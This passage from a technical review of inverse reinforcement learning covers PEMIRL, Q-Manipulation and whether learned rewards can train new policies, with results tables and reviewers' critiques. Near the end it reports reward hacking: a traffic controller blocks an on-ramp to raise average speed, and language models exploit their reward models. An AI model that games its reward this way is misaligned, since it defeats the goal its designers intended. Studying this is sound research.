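I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)]

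Suppose m specifies whether an ant should run forwards or backwards, with equal probability. If the reward ignores m, the ant's trajectory τ gives no information about m, so p(m | τ) and p(m) are both one half and the mutual information is zero. If the reward makes the ant run in the direction m specifies, the trajectory identifies m. Then p(m | τ) is 1, and the mutual information is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69, the maximum for two equally likely tasks.

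The true p(m | τ) is unknown, so PEMIRL uses the inference model q(m | τ) in its place and maximises the average of log q(m | τ). This raises the reward f on trajectories where the inference model assigns m a higher log-probability than average, and lowers it on the rest.

For a new task, the inference model estimates m from one demonstration. The agent can then run the existing policy with that m or train a new policy on the reward with that m. The published procedure retrains on the whole of f, whereas Fu and colleagues carried over only the reward term g. This should not change which policy is best, because the extra part of f is potential shaping on transitions.

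### New goals in unchanged dynamics

Yu and colleagues first tested the policies on new demonstrations without changing the dynamics. They used four simulated domains: a point moving through a maze, an ant, a robot arm sweeping an object to a target (Sweeper), and another arm pushing a mug (Pusher). The maze, Sweeper and Pusher each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, with different goal positions. The ant had two tasks, running forwards and running backwards.

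There were three methods for comparison. AIRL learned from the whole pool of demonstrations without a task variable. Meta-IL infers m from a demonstration and clones a policy that takes m as an input. Meta-InfoGAIL does the same but adds a discriminator like GAIL's. The table gives the mean true return over five runs:

| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |
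| AIRL | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |

PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the better of the two imitation methods, except on Sweeper, where it did somewhat better than both. AIRL did much worse because it did not distinguish between tasks. When the ants run forwards in half of the pooled demonstrations and backwards in the other half, a single reward can only average over the two directions.

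These scores show that the task variable works, but they are no reason to prefer learning a reward, since Meta-InfoGAIL got similar results with a discriminator that is not meant to be a reward. It is also unclear how much of the PEMIRL policy's skill came from the learned reward, because Yu and colleagues initialised the inference model from Meta-IL's and added a small cloning term to the policy's objective to speed up training.

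### New goals in changed dynamics

For the second test, they gave each system a demonstration in the original environment and then changed the dynamics, using Fu and colleagues' moved wall and disabled front legs. The goal stayed where the demonstration had put it. The systems then either ran their policies as they were or trained new ones with TRPO:

| What the agent used | Maze | Disabled ant |
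|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL's policy, run directly | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's policy, run directly | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL's policy, run directly | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL's reward, retrained | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator, retrained | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL's reward, retrained | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

The comparison between the two PEMIRL rows is the most informative because the same training run produced the policy and the reward, and both received the same kind of demonstration. When run directly in the maze, the policy headed for the old way round the wall and got stuck. On the damaged ant, it scored about as badly as a random policy had on the intact one. Retraining on the reward raised the score by about 20 points in the maze and 199 on the ant. The retrained ant turned to face the demonstrated direction and moved that way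 on its two working legs.

The other two retrained agents both failed. Yu and colleagues attribute AIRL's failure to its averaged reward. Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator, like GAIL's, becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert.

### From the scores to the goal

Yu and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from these results. Success on the damaged ant, they write, is "only possible when the inferred reward corresponds to the true underlying goal". On the project's website, Yu and colleagues put it more cautiously, as a suggestion that PEMIRL "efficiently infers the actual goal of the task". The reasoning needs four premises:

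- Policies that copy the demonstrated behaviour fail when the dynamics change.
- A policy retrained on PEMIRL's reward succeeds.
- The difference comes from what the reward contains, and not from the retraining as such.
- Only a reward that expresses the true goal could have produced this success.

NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, published three reviews of it, two of which are relevant to these premises. The reviewers liked the paper, and in summarising their opinions NeurIPS asked only for a spelling check and a look at some related work. But the reviewers also asked good questions about the experiments, and the final version answers only some of them.

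#### Do copied policies fail?

Reviewer 2 understood what "reward adaptation" meant in the results but not what "policy generalisation" meant. The confusion is understandable because Yu and colleagues use "policy generalisation" for two tests, one with new goals in a familiar environment and one in which the environment changes as well. The final caption defines the term as performance on new tasks with new dynamics. It mentions only Meta-IL's policy, although the rows under that heading include two other policies.

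The same reviewer's more serious objection was that the training demonstrations varied the goal but never the dynamics, so the policies would naturally fail when the wall moved. The reviewer suggested placing the wall randomly during training, or mixing tasks with new goals and tasks with new dynamics. The reviewer also thought the published comparison might exaggerate PEMIRL's advantage over methods that learn no reward.

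Yu and colleagues did not add such an experiment to the final paper, so the premise holds only for policies trained in a single set of dynamics. LocoFormer later worked on damaged robots without retraining, which supports the reviewer's doubt.

Varying the wall in training might not have been enough. In the test, the system receives its demonstration before the wall moves, so even a task variable that encoded the wall's position would encode the old position. The policy would also need some way to detect the change, such as observations of the wall or a memory of recent collisions. A fair test of the reviewer's idea would therefore have to change what the policy can observe as well as what it trains on.

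Meta-IL's failure on the damaged ant shows little about what happens to a good policy, because Meta-IL scored only 218.53 on the intact ant, where the expert scored 968.80. Yu and colleagues describe it as the best baseline, and its −27.86 on the damaged ant is the highest score of the three directly run policies. PEMIRL's own policy is better evidence, since it fell from 846.18 on the intact ant to −46.77 on the damaged one.

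#### Does the retrained policy succeed?

In the maze, retraining closed about 84 per cent of the gap between PEMIRL's directly run policy and the expert. In the ant task, the retrained policy earned 46 per cent of the expert's score, close to the 41 per cent achieved with AIRL's reward in Fu and colleagues' test. The ant clearly moved in the right direction, but "success" describes quite different levels of performance in the two tasks.

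The size of the effect in the maze is also uncertain. In the main result, PEMIRL scores −9.04, with a standard deviation of 1.09. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues report further experiments on what they call the same task, and the standard version of PEMIRL scores −14.13, with a standard deviation of 1.21. They do not explain the difference, which is too large to attribute to variation between runs. Either score is far better than the −28.61 of the best directly run policy, so the premise still holds.

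The appendix experiments respond to questions from Reviewer 1, who asked what would happen if m had the wrong number of dimensions. Yu and colleagues say the correct number for the maze was three. They tried one, three and five dimensions, which scored −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41 respectively. One dimension worked best, and five did only a little worse than three.

Reviewer 1 was also concerned that every environment was deterministic, as the theory behind PEMIRL assumes. Random movement makes a demonstration a less reliable guide to where the expert was trying to go. Yu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to each step in a maze measuring 60 by 100 centimetres. PEMIRL's reward led to a score of −17.39, compared with −30.58 for Meta-IL. This shows that the method tolerates a little noise, but noise this small is unlikely to hide which part of the maze the expert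 was heading for. The reviewer's related question, whether more demonstrations of a task would improve the results, remains open.

#### Is it the reward or the retraining?

Reviewer 2 observed that the PEMIRL agent goes on learning in the new environment, and asked for how long, and whether this was any better than learning the new task from scratch. The final paper gives the number of simulated steps:

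| Training | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of PEMIRL | 32 million | 13.8 million |
| Retraining on PEMIRL's reward | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| Training on the true reward | 4 million | 15 million |

Retraining takes substantial extra experience. On the ant, retraining for one task took more steps than all of PEMIRL's original training. The retrained policy starts from scratch and learns more slowly than it would with the true reward, by 35 per cent in the maze and 20 per cent on the ant. Someone who already has the true reward would therefore gain nothing from using PEMIRL's learned reward, which is useful when no other is available.

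The 199-point gain on the ant, like the gap in Fu and colleagues' test, combines the effect of the reward with that of the extra practice. Yu and colleagues could reply that the unequal experience is part of their point, and the ability to improve through further trials is an advantage of having a reward. A cloned policy can't do this because it has no measure of what counts as an improvement.

Separating the two requires comparing agents that all retrain. The results include two such agents, one retrained with AIRL's reward and the other with Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator. Both failed, so retraining alone is not sufficient. However, these are weak baselines. Reviewer 1 remarked that none of the baselines was properly equipped for the changed dynamics, but accepted that there was little else to compare with. AIRL might have done well if it had received demonstrations of only one goal, as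 it did in Fu and colleagues' maze.

The best control, reported in the appendix, tests whether the mutual-information term is necessary. Reviewer 1 had doubted that it was, reasoning that the discriminator would use m anyway because using it makes the policy's imitations easier to spot. Yu and colleagues removed the term and retrained a policy on the resulting reward in the moved-wall maze. It scored −39.24, compared with −14.13 for the full version. Both agents retrained in the same environment, so the difference must come from the rewards. The score without the term is also lower than that of any policy run directly, which shows that retraining on a poor reward can be worse than not retraining.

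This experiment supports the third premise for the maze, but it doesn't establish why the weaker reward failed. The reward may have ignored m, as Yu and colleagues predicted, or training may have gone wrong in some other way. A single score isn't enough to tell which.

#### Could a different reward have passed?

Reviewer 1 wrote that the ant seemed to require no ability to generalise because it had only two tasks, a number the final paper confirms. Yu and colleagues describe the demonstrations in this test as showing an "unseen task", but with only two directions, both were presumably in the training pool. The system had to recognise which of two familiar directions the demonstration showed, which requires only one bit of information. The harder part is whether the reward for that direction still works on a damaged body. As with AIRL's ant, any reward that favours movement in the right direction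 would pass.

The maze tests inference better than the ant does. Its 30 test goals were in positions that did not occur in training, so the system had to work out each one from a single demonstration. Maps of the learned rewards show that they follow the new goal, with little trace of shaping. This evidence is independent of the retraining scores, and it makes the claim about the goal much more believable for the maze than for the ant. Reviewer 1 still worried that the test positions might be very close to some of the 100 training positions, in which case the network would only have to fill in small gaps.

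Even in the maze, PEMIRL could find the goal without recovering the full reward. The true reward also penalises the point for moving too fast, and a map of reward against position can't show whether PEMIRL learned that part. "Only possible" is therefore too strong. The maze results support the claim that the learned reward contained a new goal's position in a form that still worked after the wall moved. The ant results support a similar claim about a choice between two known directions.

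### A second meaning of reward adaptation

Researchers also use "reward adaptation" for a problem that does not require inferring a reward. An agent that has already learned some behaviours has to learn another for a new reward in the same environment. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, trace this problem to work by André Barreto and colleagues in 2017, and give the example of a car that has learned to drive comfortably for passengers and fast for deliveries, and now has to do both.

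Formally, the states, actions and dynamics stay the same, and the new reward r is a known function of the old ones:

r = F(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, r = c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ, with no negative weights. The two uses of the term differ in almost every respect:

| | PEMIRL's reward adaptation | Vora and Zhang's reward adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The dynamics | The reward |
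| How the agent gets the reward | It infers the reward from a demonstration | It calculates the reward from known ones |
| What the agent carries over | A learned reward | Known rewards, a list of possible next states and, in one version, Q-values |
| What can go wrong | The reward may be incorrect | Learning may be slow |

In this second situation, the aim is to use the agent's experience to learn the new task faster than it could from the beginning. Vora and Zhang do this with Q-Manipulation, a method that identifies some actions that can't be the best and removes them before learning starts.

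#### Bounds on the value of an action

Suppose an agent stands in a room with two doors, and has learned separately how to collect dollars (r₁) and how to collect euros (r₂). The left door leads to a room with two exits, one paying 1 dollar and the other 1 euro. The right door leads to a room whose only exit pays 0.6 dollars and 0.6 euros. Leaving by any exit ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

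An agent rewarded only for dollars goes left, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 is more than 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An agent rewarded only for euros also goes left. When the reward counts both currencies, r = r₁ + r₂, going right is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, while going left is still worth only 0.9 because the agent can use just one of the two exits. The agent should now go right, which neither of the earlier policies does.

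Q-Manipulation can find this out from the old Q-values. For each old reward rᵢ it uses Qᵢ\* and a counterpart, Qᵢ^μ, the return from taking an action and then following the worst policy instead of the best. An agent can learn the worst policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed. The starting bounds on the new Q\* are

upper: U(s, a) = Σᵢ cᵢQᵢ\*(s, a)

lower: L(s, a) = maxᵢ [cᵢQᵢ\*(s, a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼQⱼ^μ(s, a)]

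The upper bound holds because no single policy can earn more of any reward than the policy that specialises in it. The lower bound holds because the agent could always follow the policy that specialises in one reward, and would then get at least the lowest possible amount of the others.

In the example, the upper bound for going left is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, as if the agent could use both exits. The lower bound is 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. The agent has no choices to make behind the right door, so the best and worst policies there are the same and both bounds are 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. The agent can't rule out going left yet, because its upper bound of 1.8 is higher than 1.08.

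The next step tightens the bounds by looking one move ahead. It uses what Vora and Zhang call a lite-model, a list of the states that each action can lead to, without their probabilities:

U(s, a) ← min{U(s, a), max over possible s' of [r(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ' U(s', a')]}

L(s, a) ← max{L(s, a), min over possible s' of [r(s, a, s') + γ maxₐ' L(s', a')]}

The upper and lower bounds assume the luckiest and unluckiest outcomes of the action, respectively. In the left-hand room, each exit has an upper bound of 1, so the upper bound for going left falls from 1.8 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. That is below 1.08, the lower bound for going right, so the agent can discard the left door without trying it.

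These are the rules for the monotonic version of the method, which never replaces a bound with a looser one. The basic version doesn't use the old Q-values. It can start from any numbers and replaces each bound with the result of looking ahead. Suppose the right door leads to an empty room one time in ten. Going right is then worth 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.972, which is still the better choice. The basic version has no information about how rare the empty room is, so its lower bound for going right drops to 0 and it discards nothing. The monotonic version keeps the starting bound of 0.972, calculated from the old Q-values, and still discards the left door.

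#### Why pruning is safe

The method removes an action b in state s if some other action a has a lower bound above b's upper bound. Vora and Zhang prove by contradiction that it never removes an optimal action. If b were optimal, then Q\*(s, b) would be at least as large as Q\*(s, a), and

L(s, a) > U(s, b) ≥ Q\*(s, b) ≥ Q\*(s, a)

This would put the lower bound for a above a's true value, which is impossible if the bound is valid. The pruning therefore keeps every optimal policy.

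The proof holds only if the bounds are valid, which requires accurate information. In the abstract of the published version, Vora and Zhang (2026) state the guarantee for discrete domains with an accurate lite-model. If the list of next states omits a good outcome, an upper bound may be too low and the best action may be ruled out.

They also argue that pruning reduces the number of samples needed for learning. A known limit on this number for Q-learning, the standard method of learning Q-values by trial and error, grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. Removing half the actions in every state would cut that factor to a quarter. The saving in a particular task depends on how many actions the bounds rule out.

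#### Results

Vora and Zhang tested the method in three small grid worlds and mostly chose new tasks that required different behaviour from the old ones. In Frozen Lake, for example, one earlier agent had learned to seek half of the holes in the ice and avoid the rest, and another had learned the opposite. Adding their rewards cancels those for the holes and leaves only the reward for reaching the goal.

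Averaged over 30 runs, the monotonic version learned substantially faster than ordinary Q-learning in all three worlds. It also beat two earlier transfer methods. One of these, which starts from a combination of the old policies, struggled in Frozen Lake and in a racing task because the old policies were misleading, though it eventually found the best policy. Calculating the bounds usually took a fraction of a second on a laptop.

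The advantage shrank as the outcomes of actions became more random, because the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest outcomes widened. When there was no randomness, the upper and lower bounds both equalled the exact Q-values, and the agent needed no further learning. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a list of possible next states fully describes the dynamics of a deterministic world. The agent also knew the reward, so it was solving the task by planning, while ordinary Q-learning had neither piece of information.

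The method also pruned fewer actions when the new reward was a non-linear function of the old ones, such as (r₁ + r₂)³, or contained noise. The starting bounds for non-linear functions are only approximate, so the proof doesn't cover them in the monotonic version. In most tests, the agents did about as well when they estimated the old Q-values and the lite-model from experience as when they received exact ones. In the racing task, however, the monotonic version pruned some optimal actions and settled on a worse policy as outcomes became more random, which Vora and Zhang attribute to errors in the estimated Q-values. They recommend the basic version in such cases.

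#### Why reward recovery is not at issue

These experiments do not test whether an agent can infer what a demonstrator wants, because they have no demonstrator. The agent has access to the old rewards, or retains them from earlier training, and has the rule for combining them into the new one. A high score shows that the agent learned the task efficiently, but would not be evidence that a reward inferred from behaviour is correct.

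The method also relies on the dynamics staying the same, but PEMIRL's test changes them. The old Q-values would then be out of date, and so would any pruning based on them. Suppose the two doors in the example swap destinations after the agent has discarded the left one. The left door now leads to the room worth 1.08, but the agent can no longer choose it and gets only 0.9. It does worse despite having the correct reward function, because it pruned its options using the old layout.

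## Rewards that cannot train a second policy

AIRL, PEMIRL and similar methods train a policy and a reward together. Good performance by the co-trained policy doesn't show that the finished reward could train another one. Relearning tests this by freezing the reward, training a freshly initialised policy on it, and scoring that policy with the true reward. Some learned rewards fail this test even in the unchanged environment they were learned in.

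*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method whose reward cannot train a second policy has learned a policy, not a reward. That may be enough for someone who only wants the policy, but it doesn't help someone who later wants to train a different kind of network or retrain after the robot is damaged.

### A reward that moves with its policy

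AIRL alternates between small updates to the policy and small updates to the reward. The co-trained policy has therefore been trained on a long series of rewards, but researchers keep only the last one.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in the middle, with the exit to its right and a dead end to its left. Early in training it often wanders into the dead end. The expert never goes there, so the discriminator lowers the reward for those cells and the robot learns to avoid them. From then on, the training data contain almost nothing from the dead end. The discriminator keeps changing as it learns finer distinctions near the exit, and its output for the dead end may drift upwards. This drift doesn't affect the co-trained policy, which already walks straight to the exit. A new policy starts by moving at random, finds the high reward in the dead end and stays there.

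If the co-trained policy had gone back to the dead end, training the discriminator on those visits would have lowered the reward there again. Freezing the reward removes this correction.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that older methods guarded against this problem but needed a lot of computation. Maximum-entropy IRL in its original form fully retrains a policy on each candidate reward before adjusting that reward. GAIL and AIRL save computation by improving the policy only slightly in each round, so they no longer ensure that the final reward can train a policy from scratch.

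A low score after relearning can have two causes. The reward may be highest in the wrong place, such as the dead end, in which case a better training algorithm only gets the policy there sooner. Or the reward may be highest in the right place but nearly flat everywhere else, which gives an untrained policy no guidance, though more training can overcome this.

### The maze with its wall in the original place

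Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested relearning in the maze from Fu and colleagues' experiments, both before and after the wall moved. They compared AIRL with two methods that use more information. Regression fits a reward to the true reward's values, and preference learning fits one to judgements about which of two short trajectories is better. The table gives mean true returns, with nine training runs for each retrained policy:

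| Reward | Co-trained policy, original maze | Retrained, original maze | Retrained, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference learning | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state–action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's co-trained policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same AIRL rewards did very badly, even in the original maze before the wall moved. A reward that had absorbed the training dynamics would still work in that maze, so this cannot explain the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the movements of the co-trained policy but not for the different movements of a policy learning from scratch.

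Retraining in the original environment is therefore a useful control for any transfer experiment. Without it, a low score after the wall moves could mean either that the reward depends on the old dynamics or that it cannot train a second policy in any environment.

The regression and preference methods used labels computed from the true reward. Their training data came from a fixed distribution, so it did not narrow as a policy improved. When the wall was moved, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher than those trained on the true reward, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. A learned reward can evidently be easier to train on than the true one.

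Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times, kept the run with the highest true return, and trained nine policies on the reward from that run. For the state-only reward, the confidence interval for the score in the original maze is too narrow to show at one decimal place, so this reward fails reliably. But the experiment doesn't measure how often AIRL produces such a reward.

#### Why did Fu and colleagues succeed?

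Fu and colleagues' state-only reward had led to a score of −8.82 with the wall moved, close to their oracle's. The two experiments differ in several ways that might account for the gap:

- Tuning: Gleave and colleagues used an existing open-source version of AIRL at its default settings, except that they trained it for longer, a million steps. They searched for good settings for the other two methods. Their aim was to evaluate ways of measuring rewards, not to get the best out of AIRL.
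- Training algorithm: they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, which Fu and colleagues had used.
- Form of the reward: their reward was a neural network with two hidden layers, while Fu and colleagues used a weighted sum in their control tasks. A network has more freedom to take odd values in places the data don't cover.
- Memory: Fu and colleagues' discriminator also trained on samples from earlier rounds, but the settings that Gleave and colleagues list include nothing similar.
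- Stopping point: AIRL's rewards changed erratically during training, and so did the scores of policies trained on them. A reward saved at another moment might have done better or worse.

Memory is the most plausible of these explanations, because it made a large difference in later experiments on the ant. Identifying the cause would require changing one setting at a time in the same maze. Together, the two results show that AIRL can recover a usable reward in this maze, but that a good co-trained policy does not guarantee that it has.

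### Too little guidance or the wrong destination

A simpler navigation task separates the two causes of failure. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, gave several methods four demonstrations, in which a point moved from each corner of a square to the centre in five steps. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, from the same starting areas and from areas that did not overlap with them. The numbers are squared distances from the goal at the end, so lower is better:

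| Method | Co-trained policy | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guided cost learning, a predecessor of AIRL, is the clearest example of the relearning failure. The policy trained alongside its reward reached the goal exactly, but new policies trained on that reward with the same starts and goal ended far away.

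AIRL's reward passed the relearning test here and failed only when the policy started from new positions. A map of the reward shows that it was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low everywhere else, so a policy that started off the X had nothing to guide it. The reward still peaked very near the goal, and when Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it reached the X and finished at 0.08.

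A correct reward can still fail to train a policy within a fixed budget, so this failure does not prove that a reward is wrong. In a version of the task with an obstacle, the researchers also trained policies on two rewards they had written by hand. The reward given only for reaching the goal failed to bring the policy any closer to it, while the reward given for progress towards the goal worked well.

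BC-IRL, the method that Szot and colleagues propose, tries to build guidance into the reward. AIRL adjusts its reward to tell the expert from the learner, whereas BC-IRL adjusts it according to what a policy learns from it. Each round first improves the policy slightly on the current reward. It then compares the new policy's actions with the expert's, using the loss

L(ψ) = E_expert[(π_θ(ψ)(s) − a)²]

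where ψ stands for the weights of the reward and θ(ψ) for the weights of the policy after its improvement step. Because the step depends on the reward, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in ψ would have altered the policy, and it changes ψ in the direction that brings the policy closer to the expert. The policy explores during training, so the reward has to be useful wherever it wanders. In the simple task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a hill, rising towards the goal from every side.

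However, relearning can fail with BC-IRL, which also keeps one policy throughout training instead of starting a new one for each reward. In the task with the obstacle, its co-trained policy finished at 0.08, but new policies averaged 0.62 from the same starts (standard error 0.60). From new starts they averaged 0.79, barely better than the 0.83 of an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL.

### When more training makes the reward worse

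If a reward is reliable only where its policy has been, a policy that quickly becomes skilful may leave behind a worse reward. McKinney and colleagues found this in preference learning, where the reward comes from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. A standard model of such judgements is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

where R is the total reward in a clip. If A has 2 more units of reward than B, the model predicts that a judge will choose A 88 per cent of the time. The researchers generated the judgements from the true reward with this formula, and took the clips from a policy that was training on the learned reward.

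In the Half-Cheetah experiments, the co-trained policy's total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and each reward was used to train five new policies. More practice improved the co-trained policy, but the new policies, trained afterwards on the frozen rewards, got worse. Choosing the amount of practice by the co-trained policy's score would therefore have selected the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

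The likely reason is the mix of clips. With 8 million steps, the policy was running well most of the time, so most comparisons were between two good runs. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A beginner needs a reward that distinguishes bad movement from slightly less bad movement, and the 8-million-step data contained little information about that difference. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, for example by keeping the practice fixed and changing only the mix of clips. They also found no such effect in a 10-by-10 grid world.

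A larger grid world of 20 by 20 cells produced the other kind of failure, in which the learned reward is highest in the wrong place. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into an inside and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The co-trained policy spent nearly all its time inside, so the data barely constrained the learned reward outside, and the network sometimes assigned very high values to outside cells. McKinney and colleagues calculated the soft-optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training new policies by trial and error, so insufficient training can't explain the results. Some of these policies did much better than the co-trained ones, and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

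Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, and each new policy then did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The networks give similar rewards where they have data, but their errors elsewhere are largely unrelated. If one network gives an outside cell a value of 20 and the other four give it 0, the average is 4, which is less than the value of 10 for cells inside. Averaging had little effect on the co-trained policies, so a researcher who looked only at their scores would have seen no reason to use it.

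### Repairing the reward during training

Sapora and colleagues looked for a cheap way to restore what the older methods had. They first confirmed the problem on standard simulated robots. Policies retrained on rewards from a GAIL-like method stopped improving well short of the expert on three of the robots, and on the ant they ended up with a negative score, all in the original environment. The researchers then made three main changes to the training:

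- The discriminator learns from all the trajectories that the policy has ever produced, not only the latest.
- Five policies train at once, and the reward is the average of five discriminators.
- From time to time the policy starts again from scratch, often at first and more rarely later on.

The restarts bring a beginner's behaviour back into the data at a stage when the discriminator would otherwise see only skilled behaviour. To find out which changes mattered, *EvIL* measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the ant, over the states that the learner visited:

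| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| With a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| With all past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| With restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All changes except restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Restarts raised the correlation most and a larger network lowered it, which suggests that the problem was the data, not a lack of network capacity. Training five policies instead of one raised the correlation in every version. Correlation is only a rough guide, since potential shaping can lower it without doing any harm. However, policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did much better than before, given enough time.

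"Enough time" could still be very long on the ant and on Walker, a two-legged robot, so Sapora and colleagues added a second stage that learns a shaping term to speed up retraining. In theory, the ideal potential for shaping is the optimal value function V\*, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. Using the value network left over from training the expert in its place slowed retraining on three of the four robots. The researchers suspect that this network, like the rewards, is accurate only in states that a skilled policy visits.

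They therefore searched for a potential by trial and error. Their algorithm makes 64 slightly different copies of the current potential, trains a new policy with each, and scores each copy by the area under the policy's learning curve. It then shifts the potential towards the copies that scored best. Repeating this 300 times takes 19,200 shortened training runs, which makes sense only if the simulator runs quickly and the policy will eventually have to learn somewhere that training is slow or expensive.

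The resulting rewards were also useful in changed conditions. Sapora and colleagues retrained policies in environments where 5 per cent of actions were random, and on robots with altered limb lengths and joint ranges. Policies trained on the repaired reward did better than a policy from behavioural cloning in both tests, and adding the shaping term improved them further. The cloned policy was not retrained, so the fairer comparison is between the two versions of the reward. Potential shaping can't change which policy is best, so the improvement from adding it must come from easier training.

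Another approach is to begin with a reward that someone has written and correct its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of a traffic controller rewarded for the average speed of cars. It learns to block the on-ramp, which keeps the cars already on the motorway moving fast. Their method adds a learned correction g to the written reward:

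r̂(s, a, s') = r_written(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')

In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, a simulated judge compares its trajectories with those of a modest reference policy, and the algorithm adjusts g to fit the judgements. The loss discourages corrections where the written reward already ranks the trajectories properly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse trajectory over raising the score of the better one. Because each round judges the latest policy's trajectories, the data concentrate on whatever that policy has found to exploit, while the written reward still covers places no policy has visited.

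Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the repaired rewards could reliably train new policies from different random starting points. When they trained policies for longer than the repair process had, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and a simulated pandemic, but eventually got worse in a task of giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. A reward can therefore pass a relearning test of ordinary length and still contain an error that affects policies only after longer training.

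Training language models on learned rewards has led to similar problems. McKinney and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues, whose language model learned to exploit its reward model when trained for too long. They also cite Bai and colleagues, whose reward model predicted human preferences less accurately among the responses it scored highly. The reward is less reliable there at the top of the scale, where the policy moves beyond the data, while on Half-Cheetah it was less reliable at the bottom. A common remedy for language models, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, is to penalise the new policy for moving away from a capable reference policy. This keeps it close to behaviour that the reward model has learned to score, but it requires a capable policy to begin with, which a robot learning from scratch doesn't have.

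### Carrying the reward, the policy or both

An agent that already has a co-trained policy doesn't have to discard it. Szot and colleagues compared three ways of moving to a new setting: training a new policy on the learned reward, running the old policy unchanged, and fine-tuning the old policy on the learned reward. The task was for a simulated robot arm to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals lay in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. The tests used larger cubes, up to one with 21 times the volume. The table shows success rates for tests that excluded the original region:

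| Method and what it carries over | 0.25 m cube | 0.40 m cube | 0.55 m cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL, reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BC-IRL, policy | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| BC-IRL, both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| AIRL, reward | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| AIRL, policy | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| AIRL, both | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

With BC-IRL, retraining on the reward beat running the policy at every distance, and starting from the old policy made no real difference. With AIRL, reusing the reward worked better for nearby goals, but for the most distant goals the unchanged policy did slightly better than a policy given a full course of extra training. GAIL's policy, which comes with no reusable reward, also reached 0.42 on those goals. The advantage of reusing a reward therefore depends on how far from the demonstrations the reward still gives useful guidance.

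The results in the bottom row are odd. In the smallest cube, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74 per cent of the time without further training, and a new policy trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 98 per cent of the time, yet fine-tuning the old policy on the same reward cut its success rate to 5 per cent. Perhaps the old policy had become too predictable to explore, but that would not explain why it got worse. Whatever the cause, a reward that can train a new policy may still make an existing one much worse, so a relearning score can't substitute for a fine-tuning score.

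All these tests changed the starting positions and goals but not the dynamics. They can't show how the three options would compare on a damaged arm, where the old policy would probably be a worse starting point.

### A reward that works for the wrong reason

Relearning can also succeed with an incorrect reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward network for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appears at random in one of two opposite corners. The network learned by regression from the true reward on an expert's movements, which should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour.

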